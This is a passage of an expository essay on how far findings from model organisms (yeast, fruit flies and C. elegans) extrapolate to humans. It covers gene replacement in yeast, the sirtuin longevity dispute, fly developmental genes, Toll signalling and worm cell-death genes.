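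Lee got colonies, but colonies alone were weak evidence, because the yeast's own gene might have mutated back into a working form or the human gene might have compensated indirectly. Nurse (2001), in *Cyclin Dependent Kinases and Cell Cycle Control*, recalled that eliminating the less interesting explanations took a tense month or so. Cells that lost the plasmid stopped dividing and grew long, which linked the rescue to the human DNA. Lee then sequenced the gene and found that the human and yeast proteins were identical at 63% of positions. Lee and Nurse (1987), in *Complementation used to clone a human homologue*, concluded that elements of the control mechanism were likely to be conserved between yeast and humans.

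Rescuing a fission yeast *cdc2* mutant with the human gene shows that the human protein can do whatever yeast needs from Cdc2 to grow in a laboratory, but not that human cells use the protein in the same way. Fission yeast can manage with one kinase at both control points in the cell cycle, while animals use a different one at each. In 1991, *A new human p34 protein kinase, CDK2* reported that a second human gene could also rescue a budding yeast *cdc28* mutant.

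Evidence that the protein does a similar job in animals came from frog eggs. Biochemists had purified a factor that drives the eggs into cell division, and in 1988 Nurse and his collaborators found that one of its two proteins was a homolog of Cdc2. Based on this and similar results from starfish, Nurse proposed in 1990 that all eukaryotes control entry into mitosis in the same way. The case for extrapolating from yeast therefore rested on both a human gene that worked in yeast and a protein that biochemists had found at work in animals.

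### 414 genes in one study

A famous success is weak evidence of how often human genes work in yeast, because researchers are more likely to publish a successful replacement than a failed one. In 2015 Aashiq Kachroo, Edward Marcotte and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin measured the rate. They chose 547 genes that yeast can't live without and that have exactly one ortholog in humans. They left out genes with duplicates, since a spare copy might hide the effect of losing the original. They put 469 of the human genes into a form that yeast could use, and got clear results for 414.

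The researchers disabled the yeast genes in three ways. Some strains had a promoter that a drug could shut down, and others made a temperature-sensitive protein. The rest had two sets of chromosomes, with the gene missing from one. When these strains form spores, half inherit no copy of the yeast gene and can grow only if the human gene replaces it. Seventy-three of the human genes were toxic to yeast that still had its own gene, so the researchers reduced the human genes' activity and were then able to test 66 of them.

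Of the 414 yeast genes tested, 176 (43%) could be replaced by the human version in at least one kind of strain. Adding other researchers' published results raised the total to 200 of 424 (47%). That figure could serve as a rough base rate for extrapolation, but only to similar genes, because no yeast genes without a human ortholog were tested.

The researchers then tested whether 104 properties could have predicted the outcome, including the length of each gene, how much protein the cell makes from it and how similar the two sequences are. Human proteins that matched the yeast version at more than half of their positions usually worked, and those that matched at fewer than a fifth usually didn't. Most pairs fell between 20% and 50%, where similarity predicted the outcome poorly.

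The best predictor was which other proteins a protein works with. If one human gene from a pathway or complex could replace its yeast ortholog, the others probably could too. The extremes were striking:

- **Sterol production.** Yeast and humans use much the same series of reactions to make ergosterol and cholesterol respectively, and 17 of the 19 human genes tested worked in yeast.
- **Three large complexes.** None of 13 human genes worked. Two of the complexes help to start DNA replication, and the third helps other proteins to fold.
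- **The proteasome.** This is the machine that breaks down unwanted proteins, and 21 of 28 human parts worked. Five of the seven failures were in one ring of the machine, called the beta ring, and the other two were neighbours in its lid. Every part that they could test from the adjacent alpha ring worked.

Genes for metabolism were generally replaceable, while genes for DNA replication and repair generally weren't. A statistical model that combined several properties ranked a randomly chosen replaceable gene above a randomly chosen irreplaceable one about 82% of the time. It also correctly predicted eight of ten published cases left out of the analysis. So a biologist can predict fairly well whether a human gene will work in yeast, but needs to know what the protein interacts with as well as its sequence.

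In the sterol pathway, the human enzyme PMVK replaced the yeast enzyme Erg8. The two enzymes carry out the same reaction, although they are not homologous. A successful replacement is therefore good evidence of shared function, but it does not establish common descent.

### Why a failed replacement proves little

The other half of the human genes could not replace their yeast counterparts, but most of them probably still do the same job. The clearest evidence comes from β2, one of the proteasome parts that failed. The Texas group made mutant versions of the human protein and looked for any that worked in yeast. Changing a single amino acid, from serine to glycine at position 214, was enough.

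β2 normally cuts up proteins, so one might suppose that the change had restored its ability to cut. The researchers checked by adding a second mutation that destroys this ability, and the protein still rescued the yeast. Yeast can survive without cutting by β2, provided that β2 is there to complete the ring. The original human protein had failed because it didn't fit among its yeast neighbours. The same experiment also exposes a limit of the test, because the yeast's growth gives no indication of whether the altered human β2 cuts anything.

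A protein can also fail because its partner is missing. In *A Synthetic Human Kinase Can Control Cell Cycle Progression in Budding Yeast*, Davey, Andrighetti and colleagues (2011) studied Cdc7 and Dbf4, which together form a kinase that cells need for copying DNA. Neither human protein could replace its yeast ortholog alone, because neither could bind to the yeast partner. With both human proteins, the yeast grew about as well as normal. Yet these cells couldn't form spores and were sensitive to long exposure to a drug that interferes with DNA copying, defects that a test of ordinary growth would have missed.

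Kachroo, Vandeloo and colleagues (2022), in *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution*, give two more examples. A human gene for making haem, the iron-containing part of haemoglobin, was toxic to yeast under a foreign promoter but worked under the corresponding yeast gene's own promoter. PCNA, a human protein involved in DNA replication, works in fission yeast but not in budding yeast, so anyone who had tried only budding yeast would have blamed the human protein for the failure.

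Kachroo and colleagues think changed function is unlikely to explain most of the failures among proteins in ancient complexes and pathways. They suggest replacing a whole complex at once, so that the human proteins work with other human proteins. Researchers have already done this with the histones. No one yet knows whether it would work for most of the failures.

The success rate also depends on whether one counts yeast genes or human genes. In *Humanization of yeast genes with multiple human orthologs reveals functional divergence*, Laurent, Garge and colleagues (2020) tested human replacements for yeast genes that have two or more human orthologs because the gene duplicated in the lineage leading to humans. At least one human version worked for 52 of 130 yeast genes (40%), which is close to the earlier rate, but only 74 of the 308 human genes worked (24%). In most families with at least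 one working version, other versions failed. When a yeast gene had two human versions, the one that had changed less since the duplication was more likely to work, as was the one active in more tissues.

The replaceable genes are already useful in medical research. In one study described in a 2015 review by Laurent and colleagues, researchers sequenced the gene for an enzyme called MTHFR in 564 people and found 14 variants that alter the protein. They tested the variants in yeast that depended on the human enzyme. Five variants impaired the enzyme, and extra folate, a B vitamin, corrected four of those.

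### Sir2 and the search for a longevity gene

A protein can do the same chemical job in two species and still affect different traits. Some genes that affect how yeast responds to the drug lovastatin have human orthologs involved in the growth of blood vessels, which yeast doesn't have. Researchers used this overlap to identify thiabendazole, an old antifungal drug, as a way to disrupt blood vessels. The difference in traits is obvious in this case, but it is easier to miss with ageing, because biologists use the same word for what happens to yeast and to people.

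The gene *SIR2* encodes an enzyme that removes chemical tags, mostly acetyl groups, from other proteins. It needs a small molecule called NAD to do this. In yeast, the enzyme keeps some stretches of DNA switched off. Related enzymes, called sirtuins, carry out the same reaction in bacteria, plants and animals, and humans have seven of them. Nobody disputes that this activity is conserved.

In the late 1990s researchers reported that *SIR2* also affects yeast lifespan, which they measured as the number of daughters a mother cell produces. According to *SIRTain regulators of premature senescence and accelerated aging*, inactivating *SIR2* halved this number and an extra copy raised it by 30%. In 2000 another experiment linked the gene to calorie restriction, which lengthens life in many animals. Mothers given less sugar produced an average of 26.2 daughters instead of 21.2, and the increase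 depended on *SIR2*.

In *Sirtuins are not conserved longevity genes*, Brenner (2022) argues that this was never a good reason to expect longer life in animals. In a growing culture, half the cells have had no daughters, a quarter have had one and so on, so the fraction that have had *n* daughters is at most 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. For *n* = 21.2, that is about one cell in 5 million. Any cell can start a new culture, so natural selection exerts almost no pressure to preserve a gene for its benefit to those few old mothers. *SIR2* helps them by limiting the build-up of small circles of DNA, which are not a known cause of ageing in other organisms. The argument removes the main reason to expect an effect on animals, but doesn't exclude one by some other route.

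The result did not even hold for yeast in general. Biologists also measure how long yeast cells survive after they run out of food and stop dividing, and in 2005 researchers reported that *SIR2* shortens this lifespan. By then, others had already moved on to animals. In 2001 Tissenbaum and Guarente reported in *Increased dosage of a sir-2 gene extends lifespan in Caenorhabditis elegans* that extra copies of the worm's version of the gene lengthened its life by up to 50%. In 2004 another group reported increases of 18% in male flies and 29% in females.

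In a commentary on the worm result, David Gems, a biologist at University College London, called it "almost absurdly optimistic" to study ageing in yeast, which "do not develop grey hair or poor eyesight", but he found the new evidence plausible. Ten years later he was the senior author of the paper that undermined it.

Burnett, Valentini and colleagues (2011), in *Absence of effects of Sir2 overexpression on lifespan*, checked whether the long-lived animals differed from ordinary ones in anything besides Sir2. They mated the long-lived worms with normal worms and kept descendants that still had the extra Sir2. These descendants did not live longer than normal worms. Long life was instead inherited with a different mutation in the original strain, one that affects sensory neurons. The long-lived fly strain outlived ordinary laboratory flies, but not flies with comparable inserted DNA and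 no extra Sir2. A new fly strain with even more Sir2 lived no longer than normal, and a restricted diet lengthened the lives of flies that had no Sir2.

Gems told the press that sirtuins "appear to have nothing to do with extending life" (Medical Xpress, *Is the 'longevity gene' nearing the end of its life?*, 2011). Burnett and colleagues were more careful in the paper itself, writing that they had only cast doubt on how robust the earlier effects were and had not ruled out a role for sirtuins in animal lifespan.

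Leonard Guarente, whose laboratory had produced the worm result, replied with Mohan Viswanathan in the same issue of *Nature*. They agreed that the stray mutation explained much of the original effect, but reported that Sir2 still lengthened life by 10 to 15% after they had bred the mutation out. In Alzforum's *Sirtuins’ Status Less Certain as Study Questions Longevity Effect*, two outside biologists, David Lombard and Scott Pletcher, pointed out that even if this was right, Sir2 was one of more than 100 genetic changes known to lengthen life in worms or flies, and many of the others had larger effects.

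The best reply came from experiments on flies. In *Increased expression of Drosophila Sir2 extends life span*, Whitaker and colleagues (2013) used flies that make extra Sir2 only when they eat a certain drug. Genetically identical siblings that did not get the drug served as controls, which answers the objection about genetic background. The flies with extra Sir2 lived longer, and the effect depended on the dose of Sir2. The same year, Hoffmann and colleagues reported in *Overexpression of Sir2 in the adult fat body* that adult flies lived longer when they made extra Sir2 only in their fat tissue. As contrary evidence, Brenner cites a 2016 experiment in which flies missing one copy of the gene lived longer than normal, especially when short of amino acids. He adds that the remaining effect in worms depends on the strain and on a drug researchers use to stop the worms' offspring from developing.

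In 2003 researchers reported that resveratrol, a compound in red wine, activates sirtuins and lengthens the life of yeast. Two years later other groups found that the activation occurred only with the fluorescent label used in the test. The company Sirtris still developed what it described as much stronger activators, and in 2008, before the reanalysis, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline agreed to buy Sirtris for $720 million. In 2010 researchers found that these compounds also interacted with the label and did not activate the human enzyme on its natural targets.

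Defenders of the drugs answered in 2013 that the label imitates some natural targets, and that activation depends on one amino acid in the enzyme. Brenner objects that the yeast and worm enzymes lack that amino acid, so the explanation casts doubt on the original yeast result. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Guarente co-chaired Sirtris's scientific advisory board. Brenner has long worked on nicotinamide riboside, a vitamin that raises NAD, and argues that its benefits have little to do with sirtuins.

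The general claim has little support in mice, the closest to humans of the animals tested. In four laboratories, mice with extra SIRT1, the mammalian protein most like Sir2, were healthier in some respects but did not live longer. A fifth laboratory added SIRT1 only in the brain, and one strain lived 11% longer but another did not. A different sirtuin, SIRT6, has lengthened life in both sexes of one strain but only in males of another. Studies of human variants of the *SIRT1* gene have found no link to long life.

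A 2023 review, *Chromatin*, still describes the role of SIRT1 and its worm counterpart in lifespan as somewhat controversial, but the remaining dispute is much narrower than the original claim. Extra sirtuin may lengthen life in certain tissues or strains, or on certain diets, and the evidence from flies is the strongest reason to keep looking. The idea that yeast had revealed a general control on ageing that a drug could adjust in people has failed most of its tests.

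## Drosophila: shared body-plan genes and a peculiar embryo

Yeast was little help to biologists who wanted to know how an egg turns into an animal, because a yeast cell has no head or tail. They found many of the genes responsible in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, which is about three millimetres long and grows from egg to adult in around ten days. Humans have versions of many of these genes. But the fly embryo is unusual even for an insect, and some of what biologists learned from it applies to very few other animals.

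Thomas Hunt Morgan, at Columbia University, used flies to study inheritance. In 1910 he found a male with white eyes instead of red and mated it with red-eyed females. Nearly all the offspring had red eyes. When he bred these with each other, he got 2,459 red-eyed females, 1,011 red-eyed males and 782 white-eyed males, but no white-eyed females. These results made sense if the gene was on the X chromosome, of which females have two copies and males one. A male needs only one defective copy to have white eyes, while a female needs two. In 1913 Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant used the same kind of data to work out the order of several genes along the X chromosome, producing the first gene map.

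Genes sit in a fixed order on chromosomes in animals and plants generally, but few biologists then treated the fly as a stand-in for other animals. Until the 1950s they mainly compared it with closely related species, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most of the genes they studied affected adult features such as eye colour, bristles and wings.

### A search for every gene that shapes the larva

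In the late 1970s Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus, who shared a laboratory in Heidelberg, set out to find nearly all the genes that a fly embryo uses to lay out its body. They looked at larvae, which form within a day. A larva's skin has a band of tiny teeth, called denticles, on each body segment. The skin stays intact for a while after an embryo dies, so the researchers could tell from a dead embryo what had gone wrong.

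Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard (2016), in *The Heidelberg Screen for Pattern Mutants of Drosophila*, describe the procedure:

1. They fed male flies a chemical that damages DNA, at a dose that mutated any given gene in about one sperm in 1,000.
2. They mated the males and started a separate family from each single offspring, so that each family carried the mutations from one sperm.
3. After two generations of inbreeding, they mated brothers and sisters that each had one mutated copy of a gene and one normal copy. On average, a quarter of the eggs inherited two mutated copies.
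4. When about a quarter of the eggs failed to hatch, they examined the skins of the dead embryos. Two people always looked at once, through a shared microscope, so that they would miss less.
5. They crossed mutants that had similar defects. If embryos with one copy of each mutation still had the defect, both mutations were probably in the same gene.

The pair started 26,978 families and kept almost 600 mutants, which belonged to 120 genes. By the end of each search, nearly every new mutant was in a gene they had already found, so the method can't have missed many. The 120 genes were a surprisingly small share, about 2.5%, of the genes a fly can't live without.

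Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus (1980), in *Mutations affecting segment number and polarity in Drosophila*, reported the first 15 genes that alter the pattern of segments. They fell into three classes:

- **Gap genes.** Mutants lack a whole block of the body. Without *Krüppel*, a larva has no thorax and no front half of the abdomen.
- **Pair-rule genes.** Mutants lack part of every second segment.
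- **Segment polarity genes.** Mutants lack part of every segment and have a duplicate of another part.

The classes of mutation suggested that the embryo divides itself in stages, first into large regions, then into units two segments long, and finally into single segments. If each segment had its own gene, we would expect some mutations to remove just one segment, but none did.

The method missed some genes that have a duplicate. It also missed genes whose products the mother puts into the egg, because the embryo's own copies make no difference at that stage. Later searches in Tübingen and Princeton found about 30 of these maternal genes. Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard say that they had no medical purpose and did not choose the fly as a model organism, though they think the search helped to make it one.

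### Hox genes

Another group of genes, the homeotic genes, determines what each segment grows. Certain mutations in one of them, *Antennapedia*, give a fly legs where its antennae should be. Biologists knew roughly where these genes were on the chromosomes but not their sequences or their proteins. *Hogness at one hundred* describes how David Hogness and his colleagues isolated the first one, *Ultrabithorax*, in 1979 by "chromosomal walking". They started from a piece of DNA they already had, found another piece that overlapped its end, and repeated this until they reached the gene.

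In 1984 two groups, Walter Gehring's in Basel and Matthew Scott's in the United States, reported that several of these genes contain nearly the same stretch of 180 bases. This stretch, the homeobox, encodes the 60 amino acids that the protein uses to bind to DNA. Gehring's group made radioactive copies of the fly's homeobox and applied them to DNA from other animals, under conditions that allowed imperfect matches to stick. The copies stuck to DNA from frogs, mice and humans, among others, and researchers soon isolated the matching genes.

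The homeobox alone was weak evidence that vertebrates build their bodies with these genes. It encodes only the part of a protein that binds DNA, and about 250 human genes contain one, many of which have other functions. The order of the genes was more convincing. As *Homeotic Genes* explains, the fly's main homeotic genes lie in two clusters, in the same order along the chromosome as the segments they affect from head to tail. In 1989 two groups found that the mouse's versions also lie in clusters, in a matching order. Biologists call this family the Hox genes.

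Experiments then showed that the genes have similar functions. When researchers activated the mouse gene *HoxB6* throughout a fly, the fly grew legs in place of its antennae. In 1992 a French group reported that mice without another Hox gene, *Hoxc8*, grew an extra pair of ribs because a vertebra in the lower back had developed like one in the chest. So Hox genes determine what each part of the body becomes in mice too.

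One fly Hox gene can have several human counterparts, though. Flies have eight Hox genes, while humans have four clusters of 9 to 11 genes each, according to *Homeobox Genes and Hepatocellular Carcinoma*. The extra clusters arose when the ancestors of vertebrates duplicated their DNA, and the resulting copies can share the original gene's function. A mutation with a dramatic effect in a fly may therefore do little in a mouse that still has the other copies.

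### A mouse gene that makes fly eyes

Biologists have known since 1915 of a fly mutant with small or missing eyes, and they named the gene *eyeless*. Gehring's group isolated the gene in 1994 and found that it was the fly's version of *Pax6*. Mice with a defective *Pax6* have small eyes, and people with one defective copy can lack an iris. The protein has two parts that bind DNA, and the fly and mammal versions are identical at 94% of positions in one part and 90% in the other.

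If a fly loses an eye when a gene fails, the eye needs that gene, but the gene may not be enough to start one. Halder, Callaerts and Gehring (1995), in *Induction of Ectopic Eyes by Targeted Expression of the eyeless Gene*, tested whether *eyeless* is enough by activating it where eyes don't normally grow. They used GAL4, a yeast protein that switches on any gene next to a certain DNA sequence. One strain of flies made GAL4 in the cells that become wings, legs and antennae, and another had a copy of *eyeless* next to that sequence. Neither strain grew extra eyes, but when the two were crossed, all the surviving offspring did, on wings, legs and antennae. One eye on a wing had about 350 facets, compared with about 800 in a normal fly's eye.

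When the researchers repeated the experiment with the mouse gene, it also produced fly eyes, with facets. The researchers estimated that building a fly's eye takes more than 2,500 genes, and the mouse gene evidently only has to activate them. The experiment is good evidence that flies and mice share a genetic switch for eye development, but little evidence of how a mouse builds a lens or a retina. Other researchers later found that extra *Pax6* can also produce misplaced eyes in frogs, so the effect is not limited to flies.

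Halder and colleagues called *eyeless* "the master control gene" for eyes, which goes too far. Only three of the roughly 20 GAL4 strains they tried produced adults they could study, and they didn't know whether the extra eyes were connected to the right part of the brain. Biologists later found a second *Pax6* gene in flies that acts earlier, and they have also made extra eyes with several other fly genes.

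Biologists had linked *Pax6* to eye defects in mice and people by 1991, three years before anyone isolated the fly version, so they did not first learn from flies that the gene matters for human eyes.

### Toll: the same pathway with a different trigger

Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus also found a mutant they named *Toll*, German slang for "great". The Toll protein sits in the outer membrane of cells and helps determine which side of the embryo becomes the belly and which becomes the back. On the belly side, a series of enzymes cuts a protein called Spätzle, and the cut Spätzle binds to Toll. Toll acts through two proteins inside the cell, Tube and Pelle, to remove a third, Cactus. Cactus normally keeps a gene regulator called Dorsal out of the nucleus. Once Cactus is gone, Dorsal enters the nucleus and switches on the genes for the belly side.

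By the early 1990s biologists had noticed that mammals use a similar chain of proteins in inflammation. The inner part of Toll resembles the receptor for interleukin-1, an immune signal, and Dorsal resembles NF-κB, which activates immune genes. Lemaitre, Nicolas and colleagues therefore tested whether adult flies use Toll against infection, in *The Dorsoventral Regulatory Gene Cassette spätzle/Toll/cactus Controls the Potent Antifungal Response* (1996).

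Researchers pricked flies with a needle dipped in the spores of a fungus. About a third of the normal flies died. All the flies with defective Toll died within two or three days, and fungus grew over their bodies. The same mutants survived infection with *E. coli* about as well as normal flies did, so they weren't simply weak.

The group also measured how active infected flies' gene for drosomycin was. Drosomycin is a small protein that kills fungi. In flies with defective Spätzle, Toll, Tube or Pelle, the gene's activity reached only a fifth to a quarter of the normal level. It was normal in flies that lacked Dorsal, or the enzymes that cut Spätzle in the embryo. The adult fly therefore reuses the embryo's pathway from Spätzle to Pelle, but with different steps before and after.

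According to the Balzan Foundation, researchers had reported similar receptors in mammals as early as 1994, but nobody knew what they did. Ruslan Medzhitov and Charles Janeway described one of them in *A human homologue of the Drosophila Toll protein signals activation* (1997) and linked it to immune responses. In *MyD88 is an adaptor protein in the hToll/IL-1 receptor family signaling pathways* (1998), Medzhitov, Preston-Hurlburt and colleagues traced the steps inside the cell by which the human receptor activates NF-κB, through a protein similar to the fly's Pelle. Another group had meanwhile found five such receptors, now called Toll-like receptors, and humans have ten.

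Unlike the fly's Toll, human Toll-like receptors bind directly to molecules from microbes. *Functional Insights from the Crystal Structure of the N-Terminal Domain* lists several: TLR4 recognises a component of the outer coat of many bacteria, TLR5 recognises the protein in bacterial tails, and others recognise viral or bacterial DNA and RNA. The fly's Toll binds Spätzle, which the fly makes itself. Separate proteins in the fly's blood detect the microbe and set off the enzymes that cut Spätzle.

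A biologist who extrapolated the whole fly pathway to humans would have been right about the steps inside the cell but wrong to expect a human Spätzle, which doesn't exist. In 1998, Bruce Beutler's group discovered what triggers TLR4 by studying mice that don't respond to the bacterial coat. Toll's original role did not carry over either, since Toll-like receptors play no part in mammalian embryo development. The contrast between insects and mammals also has exceptions. *The Two NF-κB Pathways Regulating Bacterial and WSSV Infection of Shrimp* describes reports that another fly receptor, Toll-7, binds a virus directly, and that some shrimp versions of Toll bind bacterial molecules.

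### Where the fly is the odd one out

The clearest example of a fly peculiarity is *bicoid*, one of the maternal genes. The mother puts *bicoid* RNA at the front end of the egg. The embryo makes Bicoid protein there, and the protein spreads backwards, so its concentration falls with distance from the front. To a good approximation,

C(x) = C₀e^(−x/λ)

where x is the distance from the front, C₀ is the concentration at the front, and λ is about a fifth of the egg's length. Genes switch on where the concentration is above their own thresholds. If a gene needs at least the concentration T, its boundary lies at x = λ ln(C₀/T). Doubling the mother's supply should therefore move every boundary back by λ ln 2, or about 14% of the egg's length. The boundaries do move back, though by less than that.

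A *Drosophila* embryo without Bicoid has no head or thorax. Most insects, including beetles, bees and mosquitoes, make a head without the *bicoid* gene, and so do vertebrates. Studying *Drosophila* alone could therefore give the false impression that animals in general need some version of the gene. It evolved from a duplicated Hox gene in one branch of the flies. Bicoid's mechanism also depends on an unusual early stage in which thousands of nuclei share a single large cell, so proteins can spread freely between them. Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard say that early vertebrate development has no parallel to this.

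Much of the fly's system for making segments is equally special. Vertebrae develop from blocks of tissue that form one after another in the embryo, timed by a repeating cycle of gene activity. In zebrafish, only one of the fly's segmentation genes has a counterpart in that cycle. The pathways that carry signals between cells are much better conserved, although the same signal can have opposite effects. For example, a signal called BMP promotes the formation of the back in flies and the belly in fish.

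Fruit flies also maintain the ends of their chromosomes, called telomeres, in an unusual way. A cell can't copy the end of a chromosome completely, so its chromosomes shorten at each division unless something rebuilds them. Yeast, humans and most other eukaryotes use an enzyme, telomerase, to add short repeated sequences to the ends. Fruit flies have lost telomerase, and pieces of mobile DNA copy themselves onto the ends instead. Hermann Muller, a fly geneticist, named telomeres in 1938 after he found that X-rays never seemed to produce flies whose chromosomes had lost their ends. His idea that chromosomes need special ends held for other species. But biologists who studied only flies would never have found telomerase, which is active in most human cancers. Carol Greider and Elizabeth Blackburn discovered it in a single-celled pond organism.

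The fly did mislead people about sex determination. Males of both flies and humans are normally XY, but a fly's sex depends on how many X chromosomes it has, so an XXY fly is female and a fly with one X and no Y is male. Many geneticists assumed that humans worked the same way until 1959, when British researchers examined the chromosomes of people with two rare conditions. They found that people with XXY were male and those with one X and no Y were female, so sex in humans depends on whether a Y chromosome is present.

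In *Drosophila*, the number of X chromosomes determines sex through a gene called *Sex-lethal*, which is active only in embryos with two X chromosomes. Houseflies have the gene too but don't use it to determine sex. The last gene in the *Drosophila* pathway, *doublesex*, is more typical, since mammals have a related gene that helps testes develop.

### Disease genes with a counterpart in the fly

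After biologists sequenced the fly's genome, Gerald Rubin and colleagues (2000) searched it for counterparts of 289 human genes in which mutations or other changes contribute to disease. They found counterparts for 177, or 61%. People often cite figures like this as a reason to study human disease in flies.

However, this count is of similar sequences, which don't necessarily share a function. Sometimes only one part of a protein is similar, as with the homeobox. The match can also be a paralog with a different function, and even a true ortholog can have acquired a new role, as Toll did. The yeast experiments were a stricter test of shared function, because the human gene had to keep the yeast cell alive.

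Even when a protein does the same job in flies and humans, its failure can look very different. The table gives examples from the genes that Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard found, with the human diseases they list.

| Fly gene | Effect of losing it in the larva | Disease linked to the human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| *hedgehog* | A continuous lawn of denticles | A single front tooth in the middle of the upper jaw |
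| *crinkled* | Thick, forked denticles | Usher syndrome, which causes deafness and loss of sight |
| *pale* | Skin without pigment | Segawa syndrome, a movement disorder |
| *faintoid* | Skin without pigment | Menkes disease, a disorder of copper transport |

The enzyme that *pale* encodes, for example, carries out a step that flies need to make dark pigment and people need to make dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. It is therefore reasonable to study the enzyme in a pale larva, but nobody could have predicted the movement disorder from the larva. Knowledge of a shared pathway can still be very useful. Vismodegib, a drug for a common skin cancer, works by blocking the Hedgehog pathway, which biologists discovered through the fly mutants.

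### Does a convenient animal give a biased picture?

Jessica Bolker argued in *Model systems in developmental biology* (1995) that the fly's peculiarities partly result from how biologists choose animals. They want species that develop fast and turn out the same every time, because these are cheap to keep and give clear results. But these traits can bring others with them. An embryo that must develop quickly may do better if its mother has already placed instructions in the egg, and one that always turns out the same must be little affected by differences in temperature, food and other conditions. Biologists who study mainly these animals may then conclude that genes fix development early and that the environment matters little. Studying more species doesn't help if biologists choose them for the same reasons.

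One reply is that biology as a whole is less narrow than critics suppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Peirson and colleagues' count of 817,239 publications, in which the share using the standard model organisms fell from around 26–28% in the 1980s to 21–22% in the 2010s. But the encyclopedia rightly notes that such totals don't address complaints about particular fields, such as the study of how development evolves. The count also doesn't show whether the other species were slower or more variable than the standard ones.

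A better reply is that an animal can be unusual in one respect and ordinary in another. The fly's speed made it practical to breed nearly 27,000 families, and the mutant stocks and records that geneticists had built up since Morgan's time made those families easier to analyse. The work revealed signalling pathways that are common to fast- and slow-developing animals. Biologists also needed the fly's genes to find their counterparts in slower animals, and then to learn which parts of the fly's system were peculiar. Bolker herself takes a compatible view in *Model species in evo-devo* (2014), describing standard and newer species as complementary.

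Her argument gives a plausible reason to doubt that *bicoid* generalizes to other animals, since a gradient that the mother sets up in advance suits a fast embryo. But it gives no reason to expect that flies would have lost telomerase or would determine sex by the number of X chromosomes. Biologists discovered those differences only by looking at other species.

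## C. elegans: cell death, RNA silencing and a complete wiring diagram

In the early 1960s Sydney Brenner, who had helped discover messenger RNA in *E. coli*, thought biologists would soon finish working out how genes function in a single cell. He wanted to study next how an animal develops and how its nervous system produces behaviour. For that he needed an animal with few cells that he could breed almost as easily as bacteria. He chose the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1965, according to *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, an essay by a former worm researcher.

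The worm is transparent and about a millimetre long, and it grows from egg to adult in about three days on a diet of *E. coli*. Most worms are hermaphrodites, which fertilise their own eggs, so even a mutant that can hardly move can reproduce. A hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, compared with about 140,000 in a fruit fly. The worm's neurons are so consistent from one animal to the next that biologists have named each one.

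Brenner's group set out to describe every cell in C. elegans and every connection between its neurons. The record of the cells led researchers to genes that matter in human cancer. But forty years after the group published its map of the connections, nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the whole worm.

### The 131 cells that always die

Because the worm is transparent, John Sulston could watch single cells divide inside living animals. He and his colleagues used a microscope to follow every cell from the fertilised egg to the adult, drew what they saw, and completed the record in 1983. The record, called the cell lineage, is a family tree that shows each cell's parent, when the cell formed and what it became.

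The tree of cell divisions is almost identical in every worm. According to *A genetic screen identifies C. elegans eif-3.H and hrpr-1 as pro-apoptotic genes*, a hermaphrodite produces 1,090 cells during development, not counting those that make eggs and sperm, and 131 of them die. The same 131 die each time, leaving 959.

Pathologists had described this kind of death, apoptosis, in mammals in 1972. It removes the webbing between a fetus's fingers, for example. But nobody knew which genes controlled it. The lineage made it possible to look for those genes, because researchers who knew where a cell should die could notice when it survived.

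It also helped that worms are still viable when these cells don't die, as *Understanding Developmental Cell Death Using Drosophila as a Model System* notes, so geneticists could breed them. Mice without the corresponding genes often die around birth with too many brain cells.

Robert Horvitz's laboratory at MIT did much of the work of finding the genes. Most have names that start with *ced*, for "cell death abnormal". The four main ones act in this order:

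1. ***egl-1*.** A cell that is due to die switches this gene on and makes the protein EGL-1.
2. ***ced-9*.** In a healthy cell, the protein CED-9 holds on to another protein, CED-4, and keeps it inactive. EGL-1 binds to CED-9 and dislodges CED-4.
3. ***ced-4*.** The freed CED-4 proteins assemble into a structure called the apoptosome.
4. ***ced-3*.** CED-3 is a protease, an enzyme that cuts other proteins. The apoptosome helps CED-3 proteins to activate themselves, and they then cut up many of the cell's other proteins, which kills it.

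EGL-1 inhibits an inhibitor, as the inducer of the lactose genes does in *E. coli*. Geneticists worked out much of the order in which the genes act by combining mutations. Losing *ced-9* kills many cells that would normally survive, and the embryos die. Worms that lack both *ced-9* and *ced-3* live and have extra cells, just like worms that lack only *ced-3*. CED-9 must therefore protect cells by preventing CED-3 from killing them.

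### The human versions

Cancer researchers had discovered the human gene *BCL-2* in the 1980s in lymphomas, cancers of white blood cells. In 1988 David Vaux and his colleagues in Melbourne found that it keeps cells alive instead of making them divide faster. Four years later Vaux, Irving Weissman and Stuart Kim put human *BCL-2* into worms, and some cells that would normally have died survived. In 1994 Michael Hengartner and Horvitz reported that *ced-9* resembles *BCL-2* in sequence, and that the human gene could partly replace a missing *ced-9*.

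More surprisingly, the sequence of *ced-3* resembled that of a mammalian protease called ICE, which biologists knew only as an enzyme that activates an immune signal. *Over Fifty Years of Life, Death, and Cannibalism* reports that rat cells died when researchers made them produce large amounts of either ICE or CED-3. ICE no longer killed the cells when researchers altered the site where it cuts proteins.

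ICE therefore looked like the mammalian counterpart of CED-3. But mice without ICE develop normally, and its main role turned out to be in inflammation. Researchers later found that ICE belongs to a family of enzymes, now called caspases, and proposed another member, caspase-3, as the closer counterpart. Making a cell produce large amounts of an enzyme shows what the enzyme can do, which may not be what it normally does.

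The worm's main contributions to the study of cell death were the idea that a protease kills the cell and the order in which the genes act. Vaux discovered *BCL-2*'s protective effect in mammalian cells, not in the worm.

Mammals have relatives of all four proteins but connect them differently. BCL-2 protects the mitochondria rather than holding on to APAF-1, the relative of CED-4. When proteins like EGL-1 block BCL-2, other members of the BCL-2 family make holes in the mitochondria, and cytochrome c, a protein that normally helps supply the cell's energy, leaks out. Cytochrome c binds to APAF-1, and together they activate caspase-9, which activates caspase-3. According to *Live or death in cells*, researchers have not detected this release of cytochrome c in *C. elegans*. Mammals also have a second route, in which signals from outside the cell activate caspases.

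The difference may be smaller than it looks. *The pro-apoptotic function of the C. elegans BCL-2 homolog CED-9* presents evidence that CED-9 helps kill cells as well as protect them. One explanation it offers is that CED-9 holds back an unidentified factor that activates CED-4 after escaping from the mitochondria. This factor would act much like cytochrome c, but nobody can be sure until someone identifies it.

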